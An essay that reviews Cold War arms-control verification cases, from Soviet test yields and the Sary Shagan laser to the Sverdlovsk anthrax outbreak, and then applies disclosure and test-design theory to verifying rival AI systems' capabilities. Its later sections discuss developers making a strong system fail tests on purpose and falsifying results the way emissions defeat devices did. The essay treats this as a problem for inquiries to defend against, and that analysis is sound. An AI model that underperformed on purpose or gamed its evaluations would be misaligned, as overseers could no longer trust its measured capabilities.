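Seismologists estimate the yield of a distant explosion from the strength of its seismic waves, using a formula based on explosions of known size. The American formula came mainly from Nevada, where hot rock deep below the test site weakens the waves. The rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan weakens them much less, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal there and the Nevada formula overestimates its yield. American scientists had seen the same error on their own territory in 1965, when the formula gave 300 kilotons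 for an 80-kiloton bomb they exploded in Alaska.

The fullest account of the dispute is van der Vink and Paine (1993), *The Politics of Verification*. It reports that in 1977 a scientific panel advising the US Air Force agreed that the Soviet readings needed correcting. But to be sure of never underestimating a Soviet test, the panel chose a correction only about half as large as the data suggested. Because seismic magnitude is a logarithmic scale, the remaining error could be large. If Kazakhstan had differed from Nevada as much as Alaska did, the uncorrected formula would have overstated every yield by a factor of 3.75. Half the proper correction would have reduced that factor only to its square root, about 1.9, so a legal test of 100 kilotons would have looked like one of 194.

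Officials then misread the random error as well. American methods were accurate to within a "factor of two", meaning that if a bomb yielded 150 kilotons, 95 per cent of measurements would fall between 75 and 300. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. That was possible, but a 300-kiloton explosion would produce so low a reading less than one time in 40, and would be just as likely to measure 600 or more. A government that cheated could not have relied on a low reading to hide it. In June 1988 the director of the American arms control agency went further and treated a weakness in American measurements as evidence of Soviet guilt. He said violations were likely because Washington could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

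Van der Vink and Paine favoured a complete test ban, and Paine worked for an organisation that campaigned for one, but their technical point doesn't depend on their politics. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also concluded that officials had overestimated the yields of Soviet tests because they had not properly allowed for geology. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests were still estimated at above 150 kilotons, but no more than random scatter would produce if every test had been legal.

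Calibration would have removed the need to guess the correction. Measuring the yield of one explosion on the spot and comparing it with the seismic signal gives a formula for that site. The 1974 treaty provided for this by requiring each side to hand over data on two tests from each geologically distinct area, but only on ratification. Some senators opposed ratification because they did not trust the yield estimates. The two governments did not exchange the data until June 1988.

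### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Private scientists reached the Soviet nuclear test site before the American government did. In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same. Ronald Reagan declined, citing doubts about verification. That autumn, at a conference in Copenhagen, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov told the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel that the Soviet government might let a foreign group set up seismometers near the site. Velikhov was vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and Gorbachev listened to his advice.

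Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was already proposing stations in both countries. The Soviet foreign ministry had turned him down, so he tried the Academy. In April 1986 von Hippel accompanied a group of Western legislators to a stiff, polite meeting with the foreign minister, then took them to see Velikhov, who began by asking whether they had any good ideas. Von Hippel and Velikhov organised a workshop in Moscow the following month, where the NRDC and the Academy agreed to place three stations around each country's main test site.

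American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan by July. They started a week before the final permission arrived, according to Velikhov in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World*. The Soviet military had strongly opposed the project. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, says the agreement satisfied the military by requiring the Americans to switch off their instruments if Soviet tests resumed. Tests resumed in February 1987, so the seismologists could not use the stations to calibrate the yield of a Soviet bomb.

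The scientists could measure how well the ground carried seismic waves. A 10-ton chemical explosion was reliably detectable 650 kilometres away in the Soviet Union, but only 300 kilometres away in the United States. Differences in background noise may explain part of this gap, but the gap fits the view that the Nevada formula overestimated Soviet yields.

The people who ran these stations came from rival states, but they agreed about policy. Both the NRDC and Gorbachev wanted to show that a test ban was verifiable, and the Central Committee of Gorbachev's party instructed its propaganda department to use the project. Their opponents were in the Pentagon. Colonel Ed Nawrocki, who had worked for the assistant defence secretary Richard Perle, later said that officials had made verification their main public objection to a ban, and that the NRDC was trying to undermine that objection.

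The Reagan administration took two years to allow similar monitoring in Nevada. In 1987 the White House also rejected a proposal from members of Congress for 12 government-run stations in the Soviet Union, while a Pentagon official complained to the Senate that seismologists had no hard data on Soviet explosions. In August 1986 the House of Representatives had voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet moratorium continued, but the Senate did not agree.

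### Two explosions that both sides measured

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, which needed no seismometers. Engineers drill a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower a cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable, and they estimate the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortens. This method too depends on the surrounding rock and on knowing exactly where the bomb and the cable are, although officials called it a direct measurement. For a bomb of about 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

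At their December 1987 summit, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side would measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. In a statement on the day of the first test, Reagan said its purpose was to help the two governments agree on how to verify the 1974 treaty (Reagan Library, 1988). Weapons scientists from both countries took part in the tests, which were held in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and in Kazakhstan that September. The American government hoped to establish CORRTEX as the standard method. The Soviet government wanted an agreement and wanted people to believe that it had kept to the treaty's limit.

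The Nevada test slightly embarrassed the Americans, because the *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX had measured the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit. The American negotiator, C. Paul Robinson, said the explosion was clearly below it. TASS, the Soviet news agency, reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, as planned. The two results are compatible, because CORRTEX was accurate only to about 30 per cent and could easily have measured a 140-kiloton explosion as 163. Soviet tests that appeared slightly too large had deserved the same allowance for measurement error.

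The Kazakhstan test mattered more to the dispute over yields. Seismologists could now compare an on-site measurement from the Soviet test site with the signal that reached stations abroad. The Soviet government also supplied the yields of five earlier tests. With this information, the Americans could work out how signals from that site related to yield, without using a formula from Nevada.

Independent scientists couldn't check the result because the American government refused to publish the data, although Soviet officials had apparently agreed to publication. They relied instead on a Soviet journal article that listed the yields of past tests. For four of these tests, a station in Norway had recorded a type of wave that travels well through the earth's crust. All four measurements fell within 30 per cent of the published yields, which matched the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX. This is decent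 evidence that seismology was precise, though four tests are few. It is weaker evidence that the Soviet figures were honest, since the points would have lined up equally well if the article had understated every yield by the same proportion.

In February 1990 the new Bush administration dropped the charge of "likely" violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments for the treaty's ratification, which it dates to 11 December.

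They can't deserve all the credit, because relations were improving quickly and both governments now wanted the treaty. CORRTEX also suited people who didn't want stricter limits on testing. It needs a hole drilled beside a known bomb, so it can't detect a secret test. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed a complete ban, wrote soon after leaving office that some in government saw this limitation as a virtue. But Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

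### A radar in the wrong place

Velikhov used the success of the seismic stations to open other secret sites. In September 1987 he took members of Congress, journalists and Cochran to a large unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. A 1972 treaty on missile defence required early-warning radars to be at the edge of a country and face outwards, because a radar that watches the space above a country is better at guiding missile interceptors. The Krasnoyarsk radar was far inland, and Washington called it a violation, which Moscow would not admit.

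The visitors took more than 1,000 photographs, and nobody tried to stop them. The two governments probably learned little new from the visit. In June 1986 the CIA had correctly reported, in secret, that the radar would fill a gap in the early-warning system and that Soviet planners had put it in the wrong place to save money and stay near transport. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member, wrote in an internal memo that it violated the treaty. The Soviet government was therefore denying what its own officials had put in writing, and the visit made the denial harder to keep up.

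In October 1987 Gorbachev offered to stop building the radar for a year, but the Americans insisted that he dismantle it. In 1989 Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, admitted the violation and said that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this claim, because Shevardnadze had signed a memo in November 1987 about what concessions Moscow might get in return for action on the radar. Soviet workers later began to tear down the radar.

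### The laser at Sary Shagan

The Pentagon credited the Soviet Union with more capability than it had at Sary Shagan, a missile-defence test site in Kazakhstan. An American booklet of 1985 showed a building there firing a beam into space, and claimed that the Soviet Union had two ground-based lasers that could attack satellites. In February 1987 Velikhov proposed inviting Americans to see the site for themselves. The Central Committee's staff advised against it because the visitors would soon notice how old the equipment was. The leadership rejected the idea within a week.

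Moscow had refused a visit because it wanted to hide how far its technology had fallen behind. An outsider who knew only about the refusal could easily have concluded that it was hiding a weapon. A refusal reveals very little if a government would refuse whether its technology was weak or strong.

Velikhov got the visit he wanted in July 1989. The ten visitors included three congressmen, two reporters, Cochran and von Hippel. They had only about three hours at the site, and they had no laser expert with them because the Soviet side had confirmed the trip after the group left home. But they were allowed to take photographs and videotape, and American intelligence experts later confirmed that this was the place shown in the Pentagon's booklet.

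The visitors' notes, published soon afterwards in *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym* (Cochran, Paine and von Hippel, 1989), list two laser systems. One combined 19 ruby lasers of 5 watts each. The other was a carbon dioxide laser with a stated power of 20 kilowatts, but only 1 or 2 kilowatts reached the mirrors that aimed the beam. The United States had a 2-megawatt laser for missile-defence research in New Mexico, at least 1,000 times as powerful as the beam that reached those mirrors. The Soviet engineers said they used the lasers to track aircraft. They had also tried to track a satellite fitted with a special reflector, but could not follow it steadily. Their computer dated from the 1960s and took punched cards.

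The visitors relied partly on what their hosts told them, but von Hippel could check some of it by looking at the equipment. In a report printed with Velikhov's article, he pointed out that any hidden laser would have had to use one 30-centimetre mirror to reach the aiming system. The mirror had no cooling and stood in ordinary air, where a powerful beam would have heated the dust on it and burned through the coating.

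He also calculated that the beam would be much weaker than sunlight by the time it reached a satellite. At a height of 500 kilometres, light of that laser's wavelength from a mirror of that size spreads to a spot about 43 metres wide. Even if all 20 kilowatts reached that height, they would deliver about 14 watts per square metre, roughly a hundredth of the strength of sunlight.

About a kilometre away, the visitors saw a huge empty vault that Soviet engineers had built around 1970 for a high-powered laser and then abandoned. The Pentagon's exaggeration of the threat seems to have begun with a real programme, which American analysts kept counting after it had failed.

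Four days after the visit, a Pentagon spokesman said that the videotape only confirmed the existing estimate and that the lasers could significantly damage a satellite, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ‘Star Wars’ Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says*. He may have meant a satellite's optical sensors, which are easier to damage than its body, but the newspaper quoted no explanation. The Pentagon was asking for $94.5 million that year for similar weapons of its own. Gaffney, by then a critic outside government, complained that the group had seen a "snapshot" of one part of a much larger effort. He had a point about sites the group had not seen. CIA analysts told the visitors that Sary Shagan might have a second laser site, and there was another suspicious installation in the mountains near Afghanistan. But the existence of other sites would not mean that the lasers in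 the photographs were more powerful than they appeared.

### A warhead on the Black Sea

Three days before the visit to Sary Shagan, Cochran's group had measured radiation from a Soviet nuclear warhead aboard the cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta. The Soviet government said that limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea could be verified. The US government disagreed, and the US Navy did not want Soviet inspectors on its ships.

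In December 1987, Gorbachev said that the Soviet Union could detect nuclear weapons on ships without going aboard. Two months later, Soviet scientists came to a joint workshop in Florida with a paper that found no technical basis for his statement, von Hippel reports. They contradicted their country's leader in front of Americans, while no scientist at the 1959 talks had broken with his delegation.

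On the *Slava*, the American instrument sat on the launcher directly above the warhead and detected gamma rays from uranium and plutonium through about eight centimetres of steel. A Soviet helicopter detected neutrons from up to 70 metres away, but Soviet instruments on a passing ship found nothing. This was an easy case because the launcher was unshielded and above deck, and the helicopter's range gave little support to the claim that warheads could be detected from afar. The experiment did not settle the policy dispute, since the Navy objected partly to having inspectors aboard at all.

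### Sverdlovsk, where the testimony was wrong

In April and May 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city closed to foreigners. American officials thought a military laboratory there had accidentally released the bacteria into the air, which would have suggested a forbidden weapons programme. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the American government in 1980 on the outbreak, spent years asking Soviet officials to let scientists discuss it.

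In April 1988 three Soviet physicians who had dealt with the outbreak came to the United States and spoke to more than 200 doctors and arms-control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge. Meselson summarised their account in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. They said a plant south of the city had failed to sterilise a 29-ton batch of bone meal. Farmers fed it to their animals, the animals fell ill, and people sold the meat illegally. The physicians reported 96 human cases and 64 deaths, and presented autopsy photographs showing severe intestinal damage.

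The Soviet account was persuasive because the speakers had been there, gave dates and numbers, and admitted serious failures by the plant and the veterinary service. Anthrax was common among livestock in the region, and contaminated bone meal had caused outbreaks elsewhere, including in the United States. The rival American account had begun with anonymous press reports of an explosion and about a thousand deaths. Meselson thought it needed a careful review, and the National Security Archive quotes him as calling the Soviet meat explanation "completely plausible". The Reagan administration had already rejected the Soviet account in a report to Congress the previous December.

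Much of what the doctors said was true. Their death toll was nearly right, livestock had died, and many victims had worked at a ceramics factory in the south of the city. Confirming these details would have made a listener more confident in the false explanation. The photographs did not settle the matter either, because anthrax that enters through the lungs can spread and damage other organs. But the doctors' account had weak points. Only one child had fallen ill, which they put down to families saving meat for adults who did heavy work. When someone asked what the military laboratory was for, one of the doctors referred the question to the Defence Ministry. Above all, no foreign scientist had been to the city. Meselson and his American colleagues recognised that they needed more evidence.

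After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team of Americans and Russians investigated the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, working in the city in June 1992 and August 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports the results. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the team relied on other sources. They checked a list of the dead, which the Russian government had used to compensate families, against gravestones, and they interviewed survivors and relatives. Pathologists had kept notes on 42 autopsies, and their evidence showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

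The team knew where 66 patients lived and worked, and mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of these locations lay in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Five patients who normally lived and worked outside the strip had attended military classes at an army base inside it, starting on Monday 2 April.

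Those classes also helped date the release. Weather records from the city's airport showed that on 2 April the wind blew along the strip, away from the laboratory, from early morning until evening. It did so on no other day between the start of the classes and the first recorded illness, and only rarely during the rest of the month. Six villages where animals had died lay along the same line, one of them 50 kilometres away. Contaminated meat would be very unlikely to cause cases along the path of the wind. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026) gives the probable cause as a clogged filter that workers had removed from an exhaust vent and not replaced.

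It is harder to tell whether the doctors believed what they told the Americans in 1988. Olga Yampolskaya, who had treated victims and joined the Soviet doctors' talks with Meselson in Moscow in 1986, co-wrote the 1994 paper. The Russian government's position wavered. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin as saying that the KGB had admitted military work was the cause, but the head of his committee on biological disarmament later expressed doubt.

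### How the cases differ

| Case | Access | Own instruments or records | Method agreed beforehand | Political permission | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 1958 | Data only | No joint measurements | Experts settled it during the talks | Both governments | Accepted, then reopened by Washington within months |
| Geneva, 1959 | Data from American tests | American only | No | Both, with conflicting aims | No agreed finding |
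| Seismic stations, from 1986 | Near the test site, but not during tests | Yes | Yes | Soviet at once, American after two years | Welcomed in Moscow, resisted by the White House |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | At the explosions | Yes | Yes | Both governments | Treaty ratified in 1990 |
| Krasnoyarsk, 1987 | One visit | Cameras | No | Soviet | Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 |
| Black Sea, 1989 | On deck | Yes | Partly; the Soviet side chose the ship | Soviet | Dispute continued |
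| Sary Shagan, 1989 | About three hours | Cameras | No | Soviet | Pentagon kept its estimate |
| Sverdlovsk, 1988 | None | None | No | Soviet | Washington did not accept the Soviet account |
| Sverdlovsk, 1992–93 | The city, but no interviews in the laboratory's compound | Interviews, graves, autopsy notes, weather records | Team chose its own | Russian | Mixed signals from Moscow |

The Joint Verification Experiment is the only case with good access, instruments on both sides, an agreed method and permission from both governments. It also came closest to ending the dispute it addressed. But governments tend to give permission once they are ready to accept the answer, so these cases can't show how much the measurements contributed to the outcome.

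Access to the disputed site mattered less than one might expect. The 1992 team conducted no interviews inside the laboratory's compound but still traced the outbreak to it, using wind records and gravestones that the laboratory did not control. The visitors to Sary Shagan stood next to the laser but persuaded nobody at the Pentagon, which had not sent its own expert or agreed to any test that would change its mind.

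American officials were wrong about the test yields and the laser, but right about the radar and the anthrax at Sverdlovsk. Some of the scientists who rightly doubted them about the yields also doubted them, wrongly, about the anthrax. Anyone who judged the anthrax dispute by which side had recently been more reliable would have reached the wrong conclusion.

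## Collecting evidence that neither side can bend

A joint inquiry needs evidence about the claim itself, whatever the record of the side making it. For an AI system, that usually means a test. Tests can expose an overstatement fairly easily, but they are much worse at exposing an understatement.

### Why a pass proves more than a failure

A system that repairs 90 broken programs in front of witnesses has shown that it can repair broken programs, provided that it hadn't seen the answers and nobody was helping it. If it fails, the witnesses learn less, because it may lack the ability, the people running it may have prepared it badly, its developer may have restricted it for safety reasons, or someone may have held it back on purpose.

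Poor preparation can greatly distort test results even when testers act in good faith. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, cites METR's finding that on certain tasks, how testers set up a model changed the results much more than switching to another version did. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become much better at hard reasoning problems by using more computing power to work through intermediate steps. A tester who limits computing power may therefore get a low score from a strong system.

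Suppose investigators think a rival's system is equally likely to be strong or weak. When its owners want it to pass a hard test, a strong system passes 90 per cent of the time and a weak one 2 per cent. A pass then raises the chance that the system is strong to 98 per cent, and a failure lowers it to 9 per cent. Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the owners of a strong system would make it fail on purpose. A pass still raises the chance to 96 per cent, but a failure lowers it only to 36 per cent. If the owners would always make a strong system fail, investigators would learn almost nothing from a failure.

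An inquiry that suspects an overstatement can therefore ask for a demonstration. A demonstration can't rule out an understatement, because a better-prepared version of the system might have passed, however often this one fails. A test score establishes only the minimum a system can do, so the inquiry needs other evidence to set an upper limit. The visitors to Sary Shagan had a similar problem, since seeing weak lasers there did not rule out stronger ones elsewhere.

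### When silence is bad news

An inquiry can also learn from what a delegation chooses not to show. Disclosure theory deals with evidence that a speaker can withhold but not forge. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently reached its central result in 1981, according to the teaching slides *Disclosure models* (2025). In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagined a salesman who can conceal any fact about his product but can't misreport one, for instance because the buyer can ask for a demonstration.

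Suppose a laboratory wants to seem strong, and someone the foreign delegation trusts has certified its test score. The score is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60 or 80. If the laboratory showed nothing, the delegation might assume the average, 50. A laboratory with 60 or 80 would do better to show its score, so silence must mean 20 or 40, which average 30. But then a laboratory with 40 would show its score too, so the delegation should take silence to mean 20. Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism", and the laboratory's best reply is to disclose everything.

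In principle the argument also works in reverse. If the laboratory wants to seem weak, listeners should take silence to mean 80, and any laboratory with a lower score should hurry to prove it. But a low score doesn't prove weakness, so the argument is less useful to an inquiry dealing with understatement, unless the laboratory can offer other evidence, such as records of how few chips it had.

Even when a speaker wants to seem strong, listeners can treat silence as a sign of weak evidence only if they know that the evidence exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why company managers keep quiet about forecasts that would move the share price without affecting the business. If some managers have no forecast, shareholders can't tell them from managers who are hiding a bad one. In the laboratory example, suppose there is an even chance that no certified score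 exists. There are then eight equally likely cases, four with no score, whose true capability averages 50, and one each with scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80. If laboratories with scores of 20 and 40 keep quiet, the silent cases average (4 × 50 + 20 + 40) ÷ 6, or about 43. Silence therefore raises listeners' estimate by about 3 points for the laboratory that scored 40 and about 23 points for the one that scored 20.

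Listeners can reduce this problem if they have good reason to expect evidence. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) shows that a listener who expects the speaker to hold more evidence draws a less favourable conclusion from whatever the speaker discloses. If the chance that a score exists rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the laboratory that scored 40 discloses it, and listeners who hear nothing estimate 29 instead of 43. An inquiry could therefore agree at the start which records each side ought to have, such as the final test results for every model above a certain size. The list would be unfair to a laboratory that had honestly failed to keep those records, so it should include only records that developers normally make.

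Silence is harder to interpret when listeners don't know whether the speaker wants to seem strong or weak. *Manipulative Disclosure* (Mezzetti, 2020) models an expert who must name a range that contains the truth. Suppose a laboratory says its score is between 40 and 60. Its true score might be 40 or 60, and in either case it might want listeners to believe 50. If they estimate 50, it gets exactly what it wants. If listeners knew that the laboratory wanted to seem strong, they would assume 40, so a laboratory that scored 60 would give its exact score.

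Mezzetti finds that experts never disclose everything they know when listeners are uncertain which way they are biased. His example is a biotechnology firm that may want its scientists to publish early results to attract money, but also to keep them from competitors. Listeners can learn more from a strongly biased expert than from one who might lean either way. An inquiry may therefore learn more from a company that openly campaigns for tighter export controls than from an institute whose aims nobody can work out.

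A speaker may also be unsure what the audience wants. *Silence is safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2022) shows that cautious firms may then say nothing, because disclosure would make their outcome depend more on the audience's preferences. A scientist who can't tell whether a high score will bring an invitation or a sanction might reasonably stay silent too. The inquiry can make silence easier to interpret by explaining how it will use answers before it asks questions.

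### What opposed experts add

If one biased expert can't be trusted to tell the whole truth, a second may help. *A model of expertise* (2001), by the economists Krishna and Morgan, examines a decision-maker who hears in turn from two experts who both know the truth but can't prove it. She always gains from consulting both if they are biased in opposite directions, because each has a reason to correct the other's exaggeration, but never if they are biased in the same direction. Even with opposite biases, one statement from each won't bring out the whole truth, but a longer debate with rebuttals may.

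That result concerns a single scale, such as overall strength. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that when there is more than one scale, two experts can usually reveal everything, even if their interests conflict sharply with the listener's. Suppose a developer wants the inquiry to overestimate its model's coding ability but to be right about its knowledge of biology. A safety campaigner who has seen the same results wants the inquiry to overestimate the model's knowledge of biology but to be right about its coding ability. The inquiry should ask the developer about biology and the campaigner about coding, because neither then has a reason to mislead.

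Real biases are rarely this simple, but the method can be adapted as long as the two experts' biases do not lie along the same line. Battaglini compares this with the 1977 debate over the American Clean Air Act, when environmentalists presented evidence about health and the car industry presented evidence about jobs. Each side almost ignored the other's subject, but Congress learned a good deal about both.

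When experts report on something measured on a single scale, theorists can construct cases in which two experts reveal everything because the listener threatens to punish any disagreement. Battaglini rejects these cases as implausible. If experts sometimes make honest mistakes, however rarely, a disagreement no longer proves that either of them lied, and the threat stops working. Scientists who measure AI systems make honest mistakes often enough for this to matter.

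In these models, both experts know the truth, an assumption that fits international inquiries badly. A Chinese delegate may have good reason to correct an American exaggeration, but he can't if he has never seen the American AI system. The two delegations are opposed experts only on subjects they can both examine, mainly released systems. On other subjects, the inquiry needs two informed sources from the same country who want listeners to believe different things.

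### Where a second source might come from

Competing companies know each other's markets and often hire from the same pool of engineers. They are more useful as sources on questions where their interests conflict, such as which of them has the better coding model. Asking both adds little when they would benefit from the same answer. Two Chinese companies that both want American chips may both prefer to seem behind, and two American companies that both want a subsidy may agree that China is catching up.

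Academics may care less about a company's success, but their published results can lag behind what a system can do. *Frontier Lag* attributes this gap partly to the time publication takes, the access researchers can get and the way they report their tests. An inquiry should therefore give more weight to an academic's report that a model succeeded than to a report that it failed.

Foreign customers can also test released models, and many have no stake in which country is ahead. However, they may not know which model they are testing. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a company hosting someone else's freely downloadable model might serve a modified, smaller or different one under the same name. Customers who get a disappointing result from such a service may therefore learn nothing about the original model.

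Outside auditors can see more than any of these. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine training processes, the allocation of computing power and a model's internal workings, and interview staff. METR's access to Anthropic is a limited example of this. To keep auditors independent, the paper recommends disclosing financial ties, preventing companies from shopping for a sympathetic auditor, and imposing a waiting period on people who move between auditing and the industry. These safeguards address an auditor's ties to a company, but a foreign delegation may worry more about ties to a country. A joint inquiry would probably need auditors from both countries, or from other countries that both accept.

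Employees can also provide evidence. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective because they can test many kinds of claim and have a long history. Employees bear most of the risk, since they may lose their jobs or go to prison for saying too much.

A second source can also make the first less forthcoming. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) explains why this happens when disclosure means giving something up. Suppose a laboratory has a score of 60, listeners would estimate 43 if it kept quiet, and showing the evidence would expose trade secrets that it values at 15 points. Disclosure is worth 45 to the laboratory and silence 43, so it discloses. If another source has an even chance of revealing the score anyway, silence is worth about 52 on average, halfway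 between 60 and 43, so the laboratory prefers to wait. An inquiry can counter this by reducing what the laboratory loses through disclosure, for example by protecting its secrets, or by penalizing concealment.

### Tests that a developer can falsify

A developer can also prepare a system to look better in a test than in use. Carmakers did this with "defeat devices", software that reduced a vehicle's emissions only during official tests. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) ask how an examiner should set a test when the party taking it can falsify what it measures, at a cost that rises with the size of the deception.

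Suppose an inquiry wants to approve every system whose true level is at least 50 out of 100. A developer gains 1 from approval and loses 0.05 for each point it adds to its score by falsification. If the pass mark is 50, any developer whose system is between 30 and 50 will falsify to reach it. If the inquiry raises the mark to 70, a developer at 50 would break even by adding the 20 points it needs, while one at 49 would lose 1.05 to gain 1. Every system at 50 or above then passes, and no other does. Developers with systems between 50 and 70 still falsify, but this helps the examiner by separating them from weaker ones.

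This works only if falsification costs enough. Suppose each falsified point costs 0.0125. The pass mark would have to be 130, but the scale stops at 100, so the inquiry can require no more than that. A developer whose system really scores 40 could reach 100 at a cost of 0.75 and gain 0.25 overall. To remove the temptation, the inquiry has to give an honest result of 40 a 25 per cent chance of approval, which means some weak systems will pass.

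Perez-Richet and Skreta find that when falsifying a test takes no effort, the test can provide useful information only if the examiner can detect the falsification. They study cases where the aim is to pass, but the conclusion matters even more when a system's owner wants it to fail, because doing badly usually takes little effort. The inquiry therefore needs to see how the developer prepared the system, for instance in its development records, because a harder or cleverer test won't solve the problem.

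Detection also changes how examiners should report results. Perez-Richet and Skreta recommend replacing pass or fail with several grades that lose value as the examiner finds more falsification. If records show that a developer spent a month training its model on practice versions of the exam, the inquiry could accept the score as evidence of the model's performance on that exam, but not of its general programming ability.

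A more decisive test is not always better. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies an examiner who tests a candidate over time and can't promise how she will test later. The risk of manipulation limits how much she can safely learn at once, because a more decisive test is more tempting to cheat. An examiner who can make binding promises does best to keep the test constant, even once she is almost certain of the answer. A joint inquiry might copy this by agreeing on a fixed schedule of modest tests instead of relying on one decisive test.

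### Rules for gathering the evidence

The most useful rule is that a developer should freeze its system before the other side draws the tasks at random. In experiments, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) found that speakers often distort the picture more by choosing which evidence to show than by concealing evidence. Suppose a system's test scores have a true average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. A developer that runs ten tests and shows only the best will report about 75 on average, without falsifying anything. Random selection also protects the developer, because the other side can't pick only the tasks that make the system look weak or dangerous.

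To establish exactly which model is being tested, the developer could record a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. A model's public name is not enough, since the company can change what runs behind it. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a test in which outsiders evaluated an advanced private model without receiving its files or revealing their questions. The model ran in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that would have stopped if its contents no longer matched the agreed fingerprint. The method has not yet been extended to the largest models, which need many linked machines. Scher and Thiergart also warn that existing chips may not be secure enough to stop a determined government.

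A random sample of tasks gives only an estimate of a system's success rate. If the system completes 60 of 100 tasks, its true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, and halving that margin takes 400 tasks. The examiners also can't safely reuse any task that the developer has seen.

Each side should bring its own instruments, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988. For AI, the instruments would be test questions, scoring software and computers for checking the results. Neither delegation then has to trust the other's equipment, and if their results disagree, they may find an error they would have missed with a single instrument. However, the host has to let foreign software near a valuable system, so both sides will want to inspect everything that enters or leaves, which could take longer than the test itself.

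Measuring inputs such as computing time can help set an upper limit on capability, which tests can't do. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and inspectors verify it. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 5.4 million, 1.8 million remain unexplained. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million to train V3, so on similar chips the unexplained hours from one month would not cover another run of that size, but those from two such months would.

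Inspectors needn't repeat all the declared work. If 5 per cent of the jobs in the register are false and a re-run always exposes a false one, re-running 60 jobs chosen at random gives a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. But both sides would have to trust the computers used for the re-runs, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Power readings are less intrusive, but they are a poor guide to what chips are doing if a well-resourced state wants to disguise it. Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in. But even a perfect count at declared sites would miss chips at undeclared ones, and a developer that found a more efficient training method could do more with the same computing time.

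The inquiry should also compare what a delegation shows in private with what it says in public. Research on cheap talk, where speakers can't prove their claims, found that a public statement to two audiences was sometimes more honest than private ones. *Lobbying with two audiences* (Koessler, 2008) finds that this advantage disappears when speakers can prove what they say, and that they may then reveal everything in private but not in public.

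Suppose a laboratory wants a defence ministry to think it strong and an export-control agency to think it weak. In a private meeting with the ministry, silence would make it look weak, so a strong laboratory shows its evidence. In a private meeting with the agency, silence would make it look strong, so a weak laboratory shows whatever evidence of weakness it has. If the laboratory stays silent in public, both audiences should draw the same conclusion, which will suit the laboratory with one of them. Koessler finds that when private talks would reveal everything and public talks would not, the speaker is always better off in public. A delegation that insists on open sessions may therefore be hiding something. Private sessions also have drawbacks: the public has to trust those who attended, and a delegation that expects leaks will treat the sessions as public anyway.

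Finally, the inquiry should grade every claim by how it was checked. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. Higher levels depend less on the company's word. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level. A joint inquiry could use a simpler scale.

| How the inquiry checked the claim | What it could write | Main remaining doubt |
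|---|---|---|
| The other side tested a fixed system on random tasks | "The system completed 60 of 100 tasks" | It may be capable of more |
| Auditors accepted by both sides saw the records | "The records support a score of about 60" | The records may be incomplete |
| An informed source with opposed interests agreed | "Two sources with different aims gave similar figures" | Both may rely on the same rumour |
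| Inspectors compared the claim with chips and power | "The declared chips could have trained such a system" | The chips may have done something else |
| Nobody outside the speaker's side checked it | "The delegation reports a score of 60" | Everything except that the delegation said it |

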